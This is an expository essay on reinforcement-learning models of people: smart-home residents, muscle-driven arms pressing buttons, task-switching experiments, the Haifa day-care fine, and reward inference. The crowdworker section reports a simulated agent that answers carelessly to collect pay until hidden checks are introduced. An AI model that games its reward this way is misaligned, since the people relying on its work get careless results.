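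The construction is simple when rewards depend on what happens after an action. Suppose continuing an activity is worth 1 whatever happens to the room. Under an alternative reward function, continuing is worth 1 if the temperature stays where the resident set it, and −9 if it shifts. In a house without a smart home, the temperature never shifts, so the −9 never applies. If a smart home shifts the temperature half the time, continuing is still worth 1 under the original function, but under the alternative it averages 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−9) = −4. The −9 could have been any other number, and years of records from a house without a smart home would not be enough to determine which.

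The simulated residents are a milder case. Their reward functions differ whenever an ordinary house is uncomfortable, so a patient observer could have found the difference by making the house uncomfortable on purpose. An observer who didn't do this would see all four residents finish their workouts.

### Two residents at once

In four further experiments, Suman and colleagues put two residents in the home together. The switching mostly disappeared, even though one temperature now had to suit two sets of preferences. In one of these experiments both residents had the relief term, and neither switched.

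However, the residents began to switch again when the researchers reran one of the experiments with a narrower comfort range and changed nothing else. The narrower range meant that the residents tolerated less variation in temperature and humidity.

*How Smart Homes Alter Human Behavior* (BINUS University, 2022), a repost of a magazine article based on interviews with the researchers, reports that residents with different preferences reordered their tasks to spend less time changing the temperature. This may partly explain why they switched less. If two residents arrange their activities so that a single temperature suits both fairly well, d stays small and a relief term has little effect. This mechanism is a guess, but it fits the return of the switching under a narrower comfort range, where the same compromise temperature would leave at least one of them uncomfortable.

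In the abstract of the journal version, Suman and colleagues write that some combinations of residents behave normally and others show the same unexpected behaviour as the single residents. But the residents described as normal still rearrange their day around a thermostat. This may be a sensible accommodation, like those housemates often make, but it is also a change in behaviour that a designer would miss by looking only for abandoned activities.

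### What caused the switching

The preprint by Suman and colleagues attributes the switching to small variations in the residents' reward structure. The relief term is the obvious candidate, and the algebra shows that it could cause the switching. The experiments don't establish that it did, because the relief term never varies alone in the single-resident experiments. C and D also have a narrower comfort range than A and B, and C has different thermal preferences.

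A narrower comfort range could be enough by itself. Suppose that discomfort is the number of degrees by which the room falls outside the comfort range, that the home keeps the room 3 degrees from the resident's favourite temperature, and that r + c is again 1.5. A resident who tolerates 2 degrees either way has a d of 1, and one who tolerates only 1 degree has a d of 2. The immediate advantage of continuing is then:

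| | Tolerates 2 degrees | Tolerates 1 degree |
|---|---|---|
| No relief term | 0.5, so she continues | −0.5, so she leaves |
| Relief term | −0.5, so she leaves | −2.5, so she leaves |

With these numbers, either change alone makes her leave. A and B are in the top left of this table, and C and D are in the bottom right. We can't tell from those two corners which change is responsible, or whether it takes both. To find out, we would need a resident with the relief term and the wider range, and another with the plain function and the narrower range.

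The experiments with two residents provide some of the missing evidence, and they support the comfort range as the explanation for the switching. Narrowing that range was the only change in the rerun, and the switching returned. One pair had the relief term and did not switch, so the term isn't sufficient in every setting. But a home with two residents differs from a home with one, so neither result settles what happened to C and D when each was alone with the home.

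Resident D is the best evidence that C's unusual thermal preferences aren't to blame, since D doesn't share them and still does badly. But the preprint's text and table are inconsistent about D.

The home's design may be part of the problem. In *Impact of Reinforcement Learning Enabled Smart Homes on Humans*, a thesis that covers the same experiments, Suman acknowledges that the home lacks personalisation because it learns only from temperature, humidity and activity. These inputs don't identify who is in the room. If the home learned to cool the room for workouts, it would presumably do so even for someone who prefers it warm, at least until enough penalties had taught it otherwise.

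Suman then builds a home that continually estimates from the thermal settings which resident it is dealing with, and learns that resident's preferences. It identifies the resident correctly 98% of the time when there are two possible residents, 91% with three, 76% with four and 67% with five. A home like this would be a good test of whether C's switching depends on the home's mistakes. If C stopped switching as soon as the home correctly identified C, then the mistakes were necessary, whatever C's reward function contains.

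The explanations are compatible and probably work together. The relief term adds no reward in a comfortable room, so it can only matter if the home gets the setting wrong. With a narrow comfort range, more of the home's errors cause discomfort. The reward function then determines whether the resident puts up with the discomfort, adjusts the room or leaves. BINUS University describes the cause as a home that is slightly off in predicting what a person prefers, which is the same process described in terms of the home's errors, but it leads to a different remedy. Engineers should improve the home's predictions if those are at fault, but if the result depends on a relief term that a modeller chose to include, someone should first find out whether people have anything like it.

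### From simulated residents to real ones

No human took part in any of these experiments, although most descriptions of the study call the simulated resident a human. François Rivest, one of the study's authors, told the magazine that the individual spent more time changing temperature and activities than without the smart home, "the opposite of the smart home objective". This individual is a program, and researchers chose the r, c and d it responds to.

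The later summaries are also less specific about the cause. The preprint's abstract says that small variations in the residents' rewards can lead to the opposite behaviour. The abstracts of the journal version and of Suman's thesis don't mention these variations. They say that a resident can switch frequently and take longer over thermal settings when the smart home is present. A reader who saw only these later abstracts could easily conclude that smart homes tend to make people restless. In the experiments with one resident, that happened to C and D but not to A and B.

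In this simulation, all the residents finished their activities when alone, but they responded very differently to the same home. The differences between them lay in assumptions that a modeller could easily have made either way. So checking a simulated person's behaviour before a system is introduced doesn't validate predictions about their behaviour afterwards. The simulation doesn't show how many real people, if any, resemble C or D.

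Ali Etemad, another of the authors, told the magazine that it would be interesting to collect real data and compare them with the simulations. Thermostat records from ordinary homes would be the easiest to get but of limited use, because people who can set their own temperature are seldom uncomfortable for long. A more informative experiment would give people a task in a room that is a few degrees too warm or too cold and slow to respond to the controls, and record whether they carry on, keep adjusting the temperature or give up.

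## Simulated arms pressing buttons

The four residents of the smart home differed in several ways at once, so nobody could tell which assumption made two of them restless. Simulated arms are easier to study because a researcher can change one weight in the reward function, retrain the arm and see whether it still presses the button. Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025) did this for hundreds of settings in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, probably the most systematic variation of reward weights in simulated users so far. They found that behaviour sometimes changed abruptly, but also that a weight could vary widely with little effect. The paper extends their *What Makes a Model Breathe?*, which covered one task and 60 trained policies.

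### The arm and its reward

The arm comes from User-in-the-Box, a simulator of people using devices (Ikkala, 2022). The arm has 26 muscles and moves at the shoulder, elbow and wrist. A neural network controls the muscles, using images from a camera, the state of the joints and muscles, and the force on the fingertip.

In the button task, the arm faces four coloured buttons and a display that shows one of the colours. It has four seconds to press the matching button hard enough, and then the next colour appears. In the pointing task, the arm must hold its fingertip inside a sphere for half a second, and in the tracking task it must keep the fingertip inside a moving sphere for ten seconds.

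The reward at each time step has three weighted terms:

$$r_t = w_{\text{bonus}}\, f_{\text{bonus}} - w_{\text{distance}}\, f_{\text{distance}} - w_{\text{effort}}\, f_{\text{effort}}$$

The bonus term is 1 when the arm reaches its goal and 0 otherwise. The distance term grows with the gap between the index finger and the target. For effort, Selder and colleagues tried four formulas. DC penalises large muscle commands. JAC adds a penalty for joint acceleration, while CTC instead adds one for sudden changes in the turning force on the joints. EJK, from *Generating Realistic Arm Movements in Reinforcement Learning* (Charaja, Wochner and colleagues, 2024), combines penalties for muscle commands, jerkiness and mechanical work.

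Selder and colleagues trained 517 policies, and a single training run could take 12 to 72 hours. To measure sensitivity, they varied one weight at a time and kept the others fixed. In the button task, the fixed values were 1 for distance, 1 for effort and 8 for the bonus. They tested each policy on 50 button presses and recorded the success rate and the average time per press, counting each failure as four seconds. For tracking, they measured the distance to the sphere and the share of time spent inside it.

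### Where the behaviour changes abruptly

With a bonus weight of 0 or 0.25, the arm moves to the correct button but usually fails to press it. At weights of 0.5 and above, it succeeds every time, both without an effort term and with every effort formula except CTC.

Raising the effort weight has the opposite effect. At weights above 10, arms trained with JAC, CTC or EJK either fail completely or press only the button nearest to where they started. *What Makes a Model Breathe?* reports that as the weight is lowered, the arm presses one button, then several, and eventually all four. Each button probably has its own threshold, because a more distant button takes more effort to reach but earns the same bonus.

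The form of the distance term matters too. Selder and colleagues used the plain distance, its square, and an exponential formula that levels off far from the target. With distance in metres, the penalties per step are:

| Distance to the button | Plain | Squared | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 cm | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.0998 |
| 30 cm | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.0950 |
| 1 cm | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0095 |

Without an effort term, an arm trained on the plain distance presses the red button with its fingertip. Arms trained on the other two formulas use the lower part of the finger, near the back of the hand, and often need several attempts. Arms trained on the squared distance are also much slower, perhaps because closing the last centimetre adds almost nothing to the reward.

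None of the three formulas specifies which part of the finger should press the button. A modeller would probably choose between them for mathematical convenience, without expecting the choice to affect the simulated person's posture.

### Wide stable ranges

Selder and colleagues put at least as much emphasis on the fact that most changes had little effect. Without an effort term, every bonus weight they tried from 0.5 to 100 gave full success in the button task. Changing the distance weight from 0.1 to 10 also made hardly any difference. They call performance and visible behaviour "quite robust to weight changes" and conclude that designers don't need to find one special set of weights.

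This is compatible with the abrupt changes because, as the theory of ties predicts, the best action changes only at thresholds, and behaviour can stay the same between them. The stable range from 0.5 to 100 covers a factor of 200, while the boundary lies between 0.25 and 0.5, a factor of 2. A modeller who chose a bonus weight of 8 could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction and still get full success, but one who chose 0.5 couldn't safely halve it. Selder and colleagues tested nothing between 0.25 and 0.5, so we don't know whether success jumps at one point or climbs over the interval.

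The width of a stable range also depends on the weights of the other terms. Multiplying all three weights by the same number leaves the best policy unchanged, so only their ratios matter. Raising the effort weight from 1 to 10 therefore has the same effect as cutting the distance and bonus weights to a tenth. This explains why arms fail in similar ways when the effort weight is too high and when the distance weight is too low.

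DC worked across the widest range of effort weights and CTC was the most fragile, but some of that difference may come from how the penalties are scaled. In the standard settings of *What Makes a Model Breathe?*, CTC penalises the same muscle commands more than four times as heavily as DC, then adds a penalty on turning force.

Stable ranges for the bonus weight don't carry over from one task to another. A weight of 8 works well for pressing buttons but makes tracking worse. Tracking gave good results with weights from 0.125 to 1. Selder and colleagues suspect the difference arises because the tracking arm can collect the bonus at every step inside the sphere, while the button-pressing arm gets it once per button.

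Another reason not to rely on these ranges when forecasting what people will do is that the method for tuning the rewards depends on already knowing the right behaviour. Based on their results, Selder and colleagues advise designers to raise the bonus if the arm reaches the target without finishing, and to lower the effort weight if it doesn't approach. Designers can do this because they know the arm should press the button, but someone simulating the residents of a smart home has no such right answer to tune towards.

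### A new optimum or a failure to learn

A simulated user's behaviour can change abruptly because the best behaviour under the new reward function is different, or because training failed to find that behaviour. The result is a prediction about a person who wants what that function rewards only if the best behaviour has changed. If training failed, the result only shows a limitation of the learning method.

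The arm most clearly fails to learn when the bonus is the only term in the reward function. It presses the green button most of the time and flails at the other three, and raising the bonus weight from 8 to 50 doesn't help. The weight of a single term can't affect which policy is best. The best policy is to press all four buttons, which other arms with the same muscles manage. Ikkala explains that rewards given only on completion are easy to define but hard to learn from. An arm that moves at random will seldom press the right button hard enough to receive the bonus.

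A short calculation exposes less obvious failures. Let B be the total discounted number of bonuses that the best policy collects at bonus weight w, and G everything else in its total reward. Let B′ and G′ be the same quantities for the best policy at a higher weight w′. Each policy is best at its own weight, so

$$wB + G \ge wB' + G' \qquad \text{and} \qquad w'B' + G' \ge w'B + G$$

Adding the two inequalities gives (w′ − w)(B′ − B) ≥ 0, so B′ can't be smaller than B. A learner that always found the best policy would therefore never collect fewer bonuses when each bonus became more valuable.

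Some of the arms do. With CTC, the arm does well at a bonus weight of 0.5 but worse at 8. The tracking arm spends less time inside the sphere at 8 than at lower weights, although time inside the sphere is exactly what the bonus pays for. Both results point to failed learning. (The measured success rate ignores discounting, so a very small drop would prove little.)

By the same reasoning, lowering the weight on effort can't reduce the reward the best policy gets from the other two terms. Yet when Selder and colleagues lowered that weight below 0.2, some arms got stuck in poor habits, and one had trouble pressing the red button. This also looks like a failure to learn.

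More likely, large effort weights change the best behaviour itself. As the weight grows, the effort penalty for reaching a button must eventually exceed the bonus plus the reduction in the distance penalty, so keeping still becomes the better choice. The arms stop reaching for the nearest button last, which fits this explanation.

The failure at low bonus weights, where the finger touches the button from the side, is harder to classify. Ending a trial early isn't obviously an advantage, because a finger resting against the correct button incurs almost no distance penalty, while a successful press brings up a new colour and a new, distant target. *What Makes a Model Breathe?* nevertheless treats the side touch as a poor strategy because it doesn't end the episode early.

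Suppose that one more button remains after this one, that reaching it takes ten steps and costs 0.7 in distance penalties, and that γ is 0.99. With a bonus of b, pressing now and then going on to the last button is worth

$$b - 0.7 + 0.99^{10}\,b \approx 1.90\,b - 0.7$$

This is positive only if b is above about 0.37. Below that, the arm does best to delay the press as long as it can, because discounting shrinks later losses. An arm that misjudges the time limit would then never press. The numbers are invented, and the threshold is higher when more buttons remain, but the example makes it plausible that the best behaviour changes at about the bonus weight where success appeared.

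Training the arm again from different starting points helps separate the two explanations. Selder and colleagues first trained each button-task setting seven times, with different random values in the neural network. If the best behaviour has changed and the method can find it, all seven runs should behave similarly. If some runs press every button and others press none, success is possible under the reward function, but the method finds it only sometimes. CTC with a distance weight of 0.2 shows this kind of spread, with a notably high standard error.

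Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, because every run can go wrong in the same way. Selder and colleagues also saved computing time by doing fewer runs where performance was poor, with three for arms without a bonus and one for arms without a distance term. More runs would have been most informative in those settings.

Selder and colleagues have published their policies, so other researchers could, without training anything, test whether the motionless arms failed to learn. They would take a policy that was trained with a low effort weight and presses all four buttons, and calculate what its movements would earn under the high effort weight. If it would earn more than keeping still, the motionless arm has failed to learn. If it would earn less, keeping still may be best, although a way of pressing that takes less effort might still earn more.

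Retraining has also become much faster. In *MyoInteract*, Bhattarai, Selder and colleagues (2026) cut training on a pointing task from 6.9 hours to about ten minutes on the same machine, or 36 minutes with a more general set-up. Seven runs of the fast version would take little more than an hour. They warn that reward weights still need careful tuning, and that a success rate stuck at 70% could mean unreachable targets, the wrong rewards or too little training.

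Behaviour can change even when the reward function stays the same. In *SIM2VR*, Fischer, Ikkala and colleagues (2024) trained two simulated players to hit targets with a hammer in a virtual-reality game. Both had the same reward function, but one practised on randomly placed targets and the other on a programme that adapted to its weaknesses. Both had hit rates within the range of 12 real players, but their predictions about fatigue conflicted. Moving the targets from the middle to the high position raised the share of tired muscle units from 20% to 24% for the player with random practice, and lowered it from 27% to 23% for the other. The real players found the high targets more tiring, which matches only the prediction from the player with random practice.

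### Judging movement by video

Selder and colleagues judged whether the movements looked human largely by watching videos, which they acknowledge is subjective. They didn't compare the arms with recordings of people doing the same tasks. Their finding that the arm doesn't need an effort term is therefore mainly about whether it presses the right button, which an arm can do with movements no person would make.

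In another game, Fischer and colleagues trained simulated players to cut through approaching boxes. With an effort weight of 0.05, the player kept its arms down and relied on its wrists, but at 0.001 it made exaggerated arm movements and sometimes took up implausible postures. Estimates of how tiring the game is would therefore be very different for the two weights.

Charaja and colleagues measured how closely simulated reaching resembled human reaching by scoring it on four known features of human movement: a nearly straight path, a smooth rise and fall in speed, a three-phase pattern of muscle activity, and a regular increase in movement time as targets become harder to hit. The most realistic movements came from combining penalties on work, jerkiness and muscle effort with noise in the muscle commands and a requirement to slow down at the target. However, Selder and colleagues point out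 that an earlier simulated arm without an effort term also reproduced well-known regularities of human movement.

*Towards a Deep(er) Understanding of Interaction through Modeling, Simulation, and Optimization* (2023) compares three reward functions with the recorded movements of people pointing in mid-air. The best match combined distance, muscle control and joint acceleration, as JAC does. In the button task, JAC was one of the more fragile effort formulas and failed at high effort weights that DC tolerated, so the formula that is easiest to tune may not describe people best. The pointing study computed movements differently and used a simpler model of the muscles, so recordings of people pressing the same four buttons would be needed to check whether its result holds there too.

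## Do real people switch when the rewards change?

Gebhardt and colleagues tested their task-switching model, which the simulated smart-home residents are based on, and found that it predicted fairly well when real people would leave a task. Other experiments changed the rewards themselves. In the best known of these, parents did something more often after a penalty for it was introduced.

### Continuing, leaving and choosing what comes next

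When the simulated person in this model leaves a task, she picks the available task with the highest expected reward. She learns the values of continuing and leaving once for each type of task, so she can use what she learned from one reading task to decide when to leave the next, even if the text is new. The value of leaving includes the reward she can expect from other tasks, so a better alternative can make her leave a task that hasn't changed.

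Gebhardt and colleagues show the effect of the discount factor γ with two tasks. Writing brings a large reward at the end, and leaving it carries a penalty except when a chapter is complete. Browsing brings a small, steady reward and carries little penalty for leaving. With γ at 0, the simulated person immediately drops writing for browsing. With a high γ, she writes to the end without a break. With a γ in between, she finishes a chapter before she browses, much as real people tend to switch at natural breaks.

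### 211 people and six tasks

To test the model, Gebhardt and colleagues ran an online experiment that 218 people completed. Most came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. Each trial offered six tasks in browser tabs, of four types: reading, typing, arithmetic and picking out pictures of aeroplanes. Participants knew how each type earned points but not how long a trial would last. The points were worth up to 3 dollars on top of a 5-dollar fee.

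The researchers used all but the last of each person's trials to estimate a discount factor, a general cost of switching, and how heavily the person weighed the switching costs specific to each type of task. They then predicted the last trial. For comparison, they also predicted it with random choice and with a short-sighted rule that uses only the true rewards and costs of the next step.

| Share predicted correctly | Model | Short-sighted rule | Random choice |
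|---|---|---|---|
| Which task comes next | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Leaving a task | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Continuing a task | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

All these differences are statistically significant. The model did no better than the short-sighted rule at predicting the order in which people visited the tasks. Its average error was 26.2, against 20.6 for the short-sighted rule and 178 for random choice. The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance.

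The figures for leaving and continuing are less impressive when combined, because people continued at 95% of their decisions. In 100 decisions they left about 5 times, and the model predicted about 4 of those departures. But it also predicted about 13 departures among the 95 decisions where people stayed (14%). It therefore predicted more than three times as many departures as occurred, and about three quarters of those it predicted never happened. These counts are approximate because the published accuracies are averages over people. The short-sighted rule was worse, with about 26 false departures. A model that correctly predicts 85% of actual departures could still badly mislead a designer who wants to know how often users will abandon an activity.

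People earned 33.2 points on the predicted trial, compared with 36.7 for the model, 34.7 for the short-sighted rule and 20.1 for random choice. Lack of practice probably explains some of the shortfall. The simulated person trained for 250 rounds, whereas participants had two to five trials and were still improving, from an average of 24.9 points on the first trial to 30.4 on the second and 36.7 on the third.

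People may also differ from the model in how they learn when to leave a task and what to do next. Chen, Held and Braem (2025) study choices when reward depends only on whether people switch tasks or repeat them. They note earlier evidence that people tend to learn at one level of abstraction at a time. If that is right, someone who starts to receive a reward for switching may spend a while working out which task brings the most reward before noticing that the reward is for switching.

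The experiment with six tasks tests how well people plan for rewards they already know. It doesn't test a reward assumption like the relief term in the smart home, because the experimenters set the points and explained them to everyone. They also excluded seven people who never switched between tasks, which is reasonable in a study of switching but removes the people who seem least likely to react to a change in rewards.

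A study of driving has the same limitation. *Multitasking in Driving as Optimal Adaptation Under Uncertainty* (Jokinen, Kujala and Oulasvirta, 2020) used a related model to simulate drivers who look away from the road to find an item on an in-car display. The simulated driver gains reward for finding the item and loses it for drifting out of the lane. The model correctly predicted how driving speed and search difficulty affected people's lane-keeping, glances and task times in a driving simulator, but the rewards stayed the same throughout. Jokinen and colleagues point out that different reward weights might produce a driver who searches better and drives less safely. A good fit at one set of weights doesn't show that people would change in the same way.

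### Patience or reluctance

Someone who rarely leaves a task early may be patient, or may just dislike switching. In the model, a high discount factor and a high switch cost both produce this persistence, so the two are hard to distinguish in the data. When Gebhardt and colleagues ran their fitting procedure twice for the same person, the two estimates of the discount factor differed by 0.20 on average.

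The estimates of the switching costs were even less reliable than those of the discount factor. They varied about as much as numbers picked at random. The weights on the costs of each task type could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, where two random numbers differ by a third on average, and repeated estimates of them differed by 0.32 to 0.38. The general switch cost could lie between 0 and 0.3, where random numbers would differ by 0.10, and its estimates differed by 0.09.

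Used together, the fitted parameters still improved the model's predictions, which matched 67% of people's choices on the last trial, compared with 54% for random parameters. The model can predict a person's behaviour reasonably well without explaining why the person behaves that way.

This becomes a problem when an AI system changes the cost of switching. Suppose a simulated person has three steps left before bed. She can finish a piece of writing, which earns nothing for two steps and 4 on the third, or pay a switch cost c and browse for 1 per step. Her action gap in favour of writing is

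$$4\gamma^2 - (1+\gamma+\gamma^2) + c$$

Two fits whose discount factors differ by 0.20 can give the same gap:

| | Patient fit | Reluctant fit |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor γ | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Switch cost c | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Action gap in favour of writing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Action gap if switching costs nothing | 0.40 | −0.32 |

Both fits predict that she keeps writing, and they give this the same probability even when her choices are modelled as noisy. If an assistant saved her place and reminded her where she was, so that switching took no effort, the patient version would still finish the piece, but the reluctant version would browse instead.

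In *Supporting Task Switching with Reinforcement Learning*, Lingler, Talypova and colleagues already present a system that automatically switches people between tasks, trained on a simulated user who acts rationally within human limits. A system like this learns when to switch from the simulated user's reasons for staying on a task or leaving it, so it matters whether those reasons are right.

An experiment could settle the question, though more records of ordinary behaviour may not. Researchers could make switching easier on some trials and see whether people start to waver. In the example, halving the switch cost lowers the patient fit's gap only from 0.50 to 0.45, but lowers the reluctant fit's gap to 0.09.

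### When people find the best strategy

In *The influence of rewards on (sub-)optimal interleaving*, Janssen, Everaert and colleagues (2019) gave the same people different reward functions and recorded how they divided their effort. Participants played whack-a-mole on a computer, in two windows that differed only in how points were awarded. They had 50 moles to hit in each trial and could divide them freely between the windows. Hitting all 50 in either window would have earned about 100 points.

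| Scenario | Points per mole in the two windows | Best split | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 in both | Any | 100 |
| Constrained | 2 in one, falling from 16 in the other | 38 and 12 | 163.7 |
| Difficult | Falling from 16 in one, rising from 0.03 to 11.3 in the other | 7 and 43 | 113.5 |

People came much closer to the best strategy in the constrained scenario than in the difficult one. The next table shows how many used the best split at least once and how many used it on all of the last five trials.

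| Experiment | Constrained, at least once | Constrained, every time | Difficult, at least once | Difficult, every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit, 48 people | 83% | Not reported | 42% | 10% |
| 30 seconds, 23 people | 70% | 22% | 17% | 0% |
| 25 seconds and more practice, 20 people | 90% | 40% | 25% | 20% |

In the easy scenario, every split earns 100 points, so a maximising model predicts no preference between them, but real players mostly avoided switching. In the experiment without a time limit, they stayed in one window throughout 174 of 240 trials. About half of the players did so on all five of their trials, though not always in the same window. Perhaps pressing a key to switch took a small effort that the points didn't account for.

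People could have got the good results in the constrained scenario without planning ahead. In the window with falling rewards, the twelfth mole is worth 2.35 points and the thirteenth 1.97, while every mole in the other window is worth 2. A player who always takes whichever next mole is worth more therefore switches windows after twelve, which is the best split. In the difficult scenario, the same short-sighted rule keeps her in the window with falling rewards for 36 moles, because the other window starts at 0.03 points. She ends up with about 101 points instead of 113.5.

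Janssen and colleagues attribute the poor results in the difficult scenario to the conflict between the two reward functions, which makes the best split hard to find. But people also had less to gain from finding it, since the best split earns only about 14 points more than staying in one window, compared with 64 more in the constrained scenario. If people choose noisily, that smaller gain alone would make their behaviour less consistent. Multiplying all the points in the difficult scenario by five would help to separate the two explanations, because it would raise the stakes without making the best split easier to find.

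With a limit of 25 seconds, most people in the difficult scenario spent more time on the falling rewards than on the rising ones. Janssen and colleagues call this risk-averse, because a player who runs out of time never reaches the large rewards at the end. It also looks like short-sightedness, so this behaviour too has more than one explanation. The best way to divide the time depended on typing speed. Slow typists were right to collect the early points, so a modeller who assumed one typing speed for everyone would have counted some sensible choices as mistakes.

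People are therefore likely to react less sharply than a maximising model when the better option gives poor rewards at first or is only slightly better. Janssen and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which some people kept a strategy they had practised under one set of rewards when the rewards changed, without looking much for a better one. People seem likely to do the same when a new device at home makes an old habit slightly less rewarding. The model's prediction should be more accurate when each step plainly shows which option gives the larger reward.

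### Workers who answer carelessly

Hedderich and Oulasvirta (2024), in *Explaining crowdworker behaviour through computational rationality*, simulate a worker who does small paid tasks online. The worker chooses a task, then answers each question carefully or carelessly. Both kinds of answer earn the pay, but a careful one takes longer and adds a reward for how interesting the task is.

With nothing to deter cheating, the simulated worker answered nearly every question carelessly. It switched to answering mostly carefully when 10% of the questions were made hidden tests, with each wrong answer lowering its reputation score and three leading to a ban from the task. This makes sense given the rewards, since careless work earned 120 units of pay per session without the checks, while the worker protecting its reputation earned 49.

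Real workers also cheat, and checks also improve their answers, but they don't seem to divide as cleanly as the simulated ones. Hedderich and Oulasvirta cite Gadiraju, Kawase and Dietze, who removed 51% of their workers on suspicion of malicious answers, and Pavlick and colleagues, who suspected about a quarter of their translators. These projects ran under different conditions from the simulation, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, many people apparently did honest work when they could have got away with less. The simulated worker's reward function has no term for honesty, or for anything else that would make the worker careful when carelessness brings a higher reward.

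The model reproduces eight known effects, such as people working more on tasks that pay more and doing only a limited search for better tasks. Hedderich and Oulasvirta compared only the direction of each effect with human data, because published studies leave out too much about the competing tasks to compare the numbers. Some of these matches are weak evidence for the model, because almost any reward function that includes pay will favour better-paid tasks, and whether pay matters more than interest depends on the weights the modeller gives them.

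A more surprising prediction is that making a task more interesting attracts more work only when the checks are in place, because a careless worker gets no enjoyment from the questions. An employer could test this on real workers by making a task more interesting, with and without checks.

The choice of learning algorithm also had a large effect. With the same rewards, the simulated worker earned an average of 10.7 per session under one algorithm, 12.0 under another and 49.3 under a third. The researchers used the third because the other two had failed to find the best behaviour, as happened with some of the simulated arms.

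### The day-care fine

In the first half of 1998, Gneezy and Rustichini studied parents who collected their children late from ten private day-care centres in Haifa (*A Fine is a Price*, 2000). They recorded late arrivals for four weeks, then introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres. Parents more than ten minutes late had to pay 10 shekels per child, less than 1% of the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels. The fine ended after week 16, and the recording continued for four more weeks.

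| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals roughly doubled and stayed high after the fine ended, but most parents were still punctual. The six centres had about 34 children each. If each child counted as one collection a day, the share of late collections rose from about 5% to about 10%.

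If the only change is that being late costs more, a simulated parent with fixed rewards and beliefs who acts in her own best interest will never be late more often, so something else must have changed as well.

Guilt is one possible explanation. Suppose the convenience of being late is worth 15 to a parent and the guilt is worth −20. Being late is then worth −5, so she comes on time. A modeller who subtracts 10 for a fine gets −15 and predicts even fewer late arrivals. But if paying makes her feel entitled to the extra time, the guilt disappears and being late is worth 15 − 10 = 5, so she comes late. After the fine ends, being late is worth 15, unless the guilt returns.

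Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that doesn't involve guilt. The contract didn't specify a consequence for lateness, so parents may have feared something serious, such as losing their child's place. They could have inferred from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst they could expect. In that case, their beliefs about the consequences changed while their rewards stayed the same. This more easily explains why lateness stayed high after the fine ended, since parents wouldn't forget what they had learned. The researchers say their data can't rule out either explanation.

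They don't claim that every fine has this effect, and they expect a large enough one would reduce lateness. In another of their experiments, students answered 50 questions from an intelligence test for a flat fee. Those offered an extra 0.10 shekels per correct answer did worse than those offered nothing extra and those offered 1 or 3 shekels. So the effect of a large incentive may not predict even the direction of a tiny one's effect.

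The economist Ariel Rubinstein, quoted by Econlib, used the day-care study as an example of "sexy" results that behavioural economists accept too readily. Truth on the Market's *Rubinstein on Behavioral Economics* (2007) describes his objections as mostly methodological. One clear weakness is that the published counts can't distinguish many parents who were occasionally late from a few who were late every day. Gneezy and Rustichini's *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005) repeated the design with a different unit of measurement. A reader's comment under the blog post *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024) describes this as a replication that dealt with Rubinstein's measurement objections.

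Later experiments suggest that people differ in how they respond to such penalties. Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, paid people in advance for a task and varied what they owed their partner if they didn't do it. On average, people did the same amount of work with no penalty, a low one or a proportional one. But when there was a penalty, people who cared more about others did less of the promised work, and people who cared more about themselves did more. When the penalty went to the experimenter instead of the partner, so that it no longer looked like compensation, people who cared more about others kept their promises more often.

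*Fee vs Fine* reports a similar split in an experiment where people could take money. A fine charged afterwards had no significant effect on the total taken, because some people took more and others stopped altogether. A fee of the same size, charged in advance, reduced the total. A reward function that recorded only the amount charged would treat the fee and the fine identically.

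## Inferring what people want from what they do

Modellers can try to estimate rewards from behaviour instead of inventing them. But the estimates depend on an assumption about how a person's rewards lead to their choices, and that assumption is bound to be at least slightly wrong. Researchers disagree about whether a small error in it causes a small or large error in the estimated rewards.

### One habit, two explanations

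Take the person who can go on reading for ever or pay a switch cost of c = 0.5 to take up drawing, with a discount factor γ of 0.95. Suppose a modeller sees that people like her stay with reading 62% of the time. The modeller knows c and γ and wants to infer δ, the extra enjoyment of an evening of drawing. If p is the probability of staying, noisy choice implies

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\left(c-\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

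The left side is about 0.5, but δ can't be worked out without a value for β. Here are the results for two values, along with what each model predicts if a new system cuts the switch cost to 0.3:

| Assumed β | Inferred δ | Staying when c = 0.5 | Staying when c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 62% | 57% |
| 10 | 0.0225 | 62% | 18% |

In the first model, she likes both activities equally and chooses haphazardly. In the second, she chooses quite reliably, and drawing is almost worth the trouble of switching. We can never tell these explanations apart by recording more of the same choice, much as we couldn't tell patience from reluctance to switch by recording ordinary behaviour.

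Although the two estimates of δ differ by only about 2% of the reward for an evening of reading, making the switch easier moves the threshold past the second estimate but not the first. The threshold for δ is 0.025 when c is 0.5 and 0.015 when c is 0.3.

Testing the switch with the lower c would quickly distinguish the two models. Out of 20 people, the first model predicts that 11 or 12 will stay, and the second predicts 3 or 4. δ cancels when we compare the two situations, so β is the change in ln[p/(1 − p)] divided by the change in c.

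### A tiny bias and a huge error

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies how much errors in the model of a person affect the inferred reward. It measures the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model gives every choice its true probability and grows as the model's probabilities move further from the true ones.

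They first show how to construct a person who behaves almost exactly as an assumed model predicts, but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. The squared error is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards. This construction works for any task with a continuous range of actions, any assumed model and any set of observed actions.

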